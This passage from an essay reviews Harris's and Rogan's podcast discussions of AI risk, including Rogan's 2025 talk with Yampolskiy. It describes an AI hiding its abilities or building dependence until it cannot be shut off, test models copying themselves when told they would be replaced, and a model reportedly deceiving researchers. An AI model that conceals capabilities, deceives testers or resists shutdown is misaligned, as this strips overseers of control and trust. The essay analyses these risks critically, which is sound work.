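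Pinker had made the same comparison a year earlier, when he wrote that the fear of runaway computers was closer to the Y2K bug than to the Manhattan Project. Y2K was the worry that older software would fail when the year 2000 began. The date change caused little damage, after companies and governments had spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing their computers.

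## How Rogan responded, and what both men said later

The written accounts of the AI segment quote Harris but not Rogan, so they don't show what Rogan accepted, questioned or added. Rogan presumably asked the question about global poverty that led Harris to AI, since he was the only interviewer. There is much better evidence of what Rogan thought in 2025, but he could have changed his mind in those nine years, especially after ChatGPT was released.

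### The reception in June 2016

Listeners disagreed about whether Rogan challenges his guests. One commenter on Spingies's post complained that he "generally buys into whatever his guests happen to be peddling". Another replied that Rogan knows something about many fields, often admits he might be wrong, and pushes back more than the interviewer Dave Rubin does. A third thought his weakness was being too open to bizarre ideas rather than claiming to have the answers.

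The argument began when Rogan, who had been strongly impressed by walking into a big room full of marijuana, wondered whether plants might be conscious. One listener, a musician, objected that brains react to the chemicals in a plant, and that the plant only delivers them, as a fork delivers a pie. That criticism is fair but unrelated to how Rogan handled AI. The critics and defenders were also a handful of readers of one blog, several of them already fans of Harris.

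The reader who raised thermodynamics under the same post also suggested that a program that learned very fast might build a simulation and live in it, since that would use little energy and offer plenty to learn, and so would have no need to take anything from people. This is plausible for some goals, but the program would still run on hardware that someone can unplug, so it might still try to secure its power supply.

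On 5 June 2016, Rogan's YouTube channel also published a separate clip of Harris talking about Donald Trump. Glasp's *Sam Harris' Dissection Of Donald Trump (from Joe Rogan Experience #804)* (2016) lists it at 2.4 million views. 33rd Square credits its quotations to a source called Joe Rogan University, so at least one excerpt about AI circulated as well. The Trump clip's view count doesn't show how many people listened as far as the AI segment, or whether the segment changed anyone's mind.

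### Rogan's view in 2025

In July 2025 Rogan discussed AI risk with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who believes that nobody can control a superintelligence indefinitely. Speak's *#2345* includes a machine-made transcript that is garbled in places but mostly easy to follow. In the first eighteen minutes Rogan asks for many explanations and offers several ideas of his own. The only real objection he raises to Yampolskiy's view is someone else's.

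Rogan starts by asking whom to trust. He says people with money in AI tell him it will be good for humanity, and then he hears people like Yampolskiy and thinks, "why do I believe him?" Yampolskiy answers that the two sides aren't so clearly divided, because the heads of the AI companies have warned of the danger too. Rogan still brings up money several times. When companies say they can control the technology, he feels he is "being gaslit", and he adds, "I don't believe that they believe it."

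A financial interest is a good reason to check what someone says, but it doesn't make the claim false. It also can't explain why executives would warn that their own product might kill everyone. But Rogan overstates the developers' view when he describes them as "sure" they are building something that will destroy the human race. Yampolskiy had just put their estimates at around 30%, which is alarming but far from certain.

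Yampolskiy later says that surveys of machine learning experts give the same 30%, and Rogan does not challenge him. That figure is too high for the field as a whole. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed nearly 2,800 AI researchers in late 2023, and the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly terrible outcome was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. The listeners who found Rogan too accepting in 2016 could reasonably cite this exchange as support.

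### Hidden abilities and the off switch

Rogan's most interesting contribution is to ask how anyone would know that an AI had become capable of long-term strategy, since in its position he would hide his abilities. Yampolskiy agrees that people wouldn't know. He adds that such a system wouldn't have to attack anyone, because it could make itself useful until people relied on it and had given up control without deciding to.

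This route to disaster is slower than the intelligence explosion in the TED talk, and it doesn't require a machine to improve itself. Rogan readily accepts the idea. He mentions that he no longer knows any phone numbers, and he imagines an AI gradually increasing its abilities and people's dependence on it "to the point where we can't shut it off".

An AI that seems limited may be pretending or may just be limited, so a lack of evidence for hidden abilities can start to look like evidence for them. But testers can look for pretence, for example by checking whether a model does worse when it has a reason to fail. According to the *Wall Street Journal* report on GPT-6.1 Astra, the model tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers in internal testing, so concealment is a real problem, though it doesn't always succeed.

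Some of Rogan's evidence is shaky. He cites a recent study as showing that regular ChatGPT users lost cognitive function. He probably means an MIT experiment with 54 participants, which found weaker brain connectivity while people wrote essays with ChatGPT's help. Using ChatGPT this way may be a bad way to learn to write, but weaker connectivity during the task is not a lasting decline.

He also says that a version of ChatGPT, about to be replaced, began uploading itself to other servers and leaving messages for its future self. He seems to be combining several safety tests from the months before. In some of them, researchers gave models a goal and planted evidence that they would soon be replaced. A few models did try to copy themselves, but only within a simulated environment, and no model had escaped. Like Harris's Alzheimer's machine, a model could behave this way without the "survival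 instincts" Rogan sees in it.

Rogan often talks about whether AI is sentient. Yampolskiy tells him that this is a separate issue from safety, which depends on how well a system can plan and solve problems.

### The race and the demand for perfection

Rogan describes the arms race much as Harris did in 2016. He says China and probably Russia are developing the same technology, so "you have to do it because if you don't, the enemy has it", and it would be far worse if the enemy got it first. Yampolskiy compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated.

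But Yampolskiy thinks an uncontrolled superintelligence would be just as deadly no matter who built it. If both governments believed that, the dilemma would disappear, because neither would gain anything by building one. The race therefore depends on at least one side thinking it could stay in control. It would also continue if leaders wanted ordinary military AI, which Yampolskiy accepts is useful in the short term, and couldn't tell at what point it would stop being safe.

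Yampolskiy then explains why he thinks safety must be perfect. If a system makes one mistake in a billion decisions and makes a billion decisions a minute, he says, people are finished within ten minutes. Such a system would make about ten mistakes in that time, with roughly a one in 22,000 chance of making none. But not every mistake has to be fatal. If only one in a million were, the first fatal mistake would come after about two years on average. People could repair the system in that time, provided it didn't prevent them.

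Rogan doesn't question the calculation and goes back to stock options. He raises his one objection a little later. He calls Yampolskiy's case "logical", then says that Marc Andreessen and many others think this is "just fear mongering". Yampolskiy replies that computer scientists normally plan for the worst case. Planning this way is good practice, but it doesn't show how likely the worst case is, and Rogan could have pressed him on that.

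He does draw a conclusion of his own, that "it would take superintelligence to create a safety mechanism to control superintelligence". Yampolskiy agrees and calls it a catch-22. Prison guards hold people more intelligent than themselves, so a controller doesn't always have to be cleverer than what it controls. But guards know roughly what a prisoner can do, and nobody would know that about a superintelligence. Developers might avoid the catch-22 by using each generation of AI to check a slightly stronger one, but an early error could then spread to every later generation.

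### Humanity's successor

Rogan also asks whether creating a better form of life might be "the role of the human race". He suggests the same thing may happen throughout the cosmos, wherever curious creatures keep inventing things. Yampolskiy says many people regard this as an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens in such a large universe.

It is a poor answer by itself. If civilisations kept replacing themselves with superintelligent machines, we should wonder why we don't see the machines. Even if this happened everywhere, it wouldn't follow that humans should do it, just as the extinction of most species doesn't show that extinction is their purpose.

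Yampolskiy's objection is more personal. Some people now discuss which qualities a successor should have, such as a love of art, but he says he isn't ready to give up on humans yet. He wouldn't care whether machines that killed his family liked poetry. Rogan answers that poetry only matters to people and "doesn't mean jack shit to a flower". Rogan seems interested in the idea of a successor without quite endorsing it. If human values matter only to humans, humans have no reason to hand over to a successor that doesn't share them.

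Rogan expects a superintelligence to see people as people see chimpanzees. Chimpanzees are great, he says, but "don't give them guns" or let them make geopolitical decisions. This is milder than Harris's comparison to ants, because the chimpanzees survive. If people never regained their freedom, the outcome would still be an existential catastrophe by the usual definition.

In episode #2331, about a month before he spoke with Yampolskiy, Rogan spent roughly twelve minutes on AI safety and was appalled by a proposal in Congress to block AI regulation for ten years. The Senate removed the proposal from the budget bill on 1 July 2025. Rogan told Yampolskiy that the arrival of uncontrollable AI "seems so inevitable", but he evidently thought it mattered whether governments could pass laws about it.

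### What Harris kept and what he changed

Harris was still pessimistic in 2023, when the podcast host Steven Bartlett asked him about the TED talk and whether he was optimistic about humanity's chances of survival. "I can't say I'm optimistic," Harris replied, according to The Singju Post's transcript of the interview, *ChatGPT Could Be The Start Of The End!* Like Rogan, Bartlett had unnecessarily made sentience a condition of the risk, describing the talk as a warning about AI reaching a certain level of "sentience and intelligence".

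Harris told Bartlett that he worried about the misuse of AI in the near term and the alignment of more powerful systems later. The first worry was largely absent from the talk, which was about what would happen once machines overtook people. Weaker systems can do harm long before that if people use them to spread lies or commit fraud. On the second worry, according to Video Highlight's *WARNING*, a machine-made summary of the interview, he argued that once AI surpasses human intelligence, its effects will be hard to control or reverse. That is close to his position in 2016.

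Harris told Rogan that a self-improving system would have instant access to all human knowledge "if we give it access to the Internet", as 33rd Square quotes him. He treated this as a decision people had yet to make, but companies have since routinely connected their models to the internet without first finding out how to control a superintelligence.

Harris's economic argument became more definite. The Daily Wire reported an April interview in which he told Rogan that AI and automation would make virtually everyone redundant, which he called a good thing. The article has no date, but the site launched in September 2015 and Harris didn't appear on the show in April 2016, so the interview almost certainly came after #804. He mentioned Frisbee again, as he had in the TED talk, but now added that society needed a politics that "decouples a person's claim on existence from doing profitable work".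 He and Rogan also discussed a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone.

In that interview Harris blamed a "hangover from Calvinism" for people's reluctance to accept handouts or pay for their neighbours'. That may be part of the problem, but The Daily Wire raised another, complaining that he hadn't discussed the growth of government power. If most people lived on a state payment, whoever controlled it would have great power over them, even if it was generous.

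In *Escaping an Anti-Human Future*, an April episode of his own podcast, Sam Harris (2026) discussed a closely related problem, the "intelligence curse", and its implications for political power with the technology ethicist Tristan Harris. The name comes from the resource curse, in which governments that live on oil revenue depend less on taxpayers and often treat them worse. If AI produced most of a country's wealth, its rulers might likewise stop needing the population. This undermines Sam Harris's earlier forecast that the rich would eventually share their wealth for fear of angry crowds. Strikes would not threaten an employer that had no workers, and automated guards could make riots less of a threat.

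The two men also discussed the race between AI companies and possible cooperation between the United States and China. In the TED talk, Harris had been more concerned with how foreign governments would react to an American breakthrough. Cooperation also fits his 2016 aims better than the Manhattan Project he proposed.

Harris has also shown more interest in near-term forecasts. He set no deadline in the talk, but in June 2025 he interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. The interview doesn't mean that Harris accepts the forecast.

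Claims that Harris dropped are harder to find. The clearest candidate is the idea in his Edge essay that machines would acquire new values. He seems to have given it up by the time he spoke to Yudkowsky in 2018.

Sam Harris's complaint about people's attitudes now focuses on a smaller group. In 2016 he said that most people seemed "unable to marshal an appropriate emotional response" to the danger, as Davey quotes him. Ten years later, he and Tristan Harris discussed technology executives who are indifferent to the risk of extinction. That is a more serious charge, because most of his 2016 audience had probably never thought about the danger, and they weren't building the machines.
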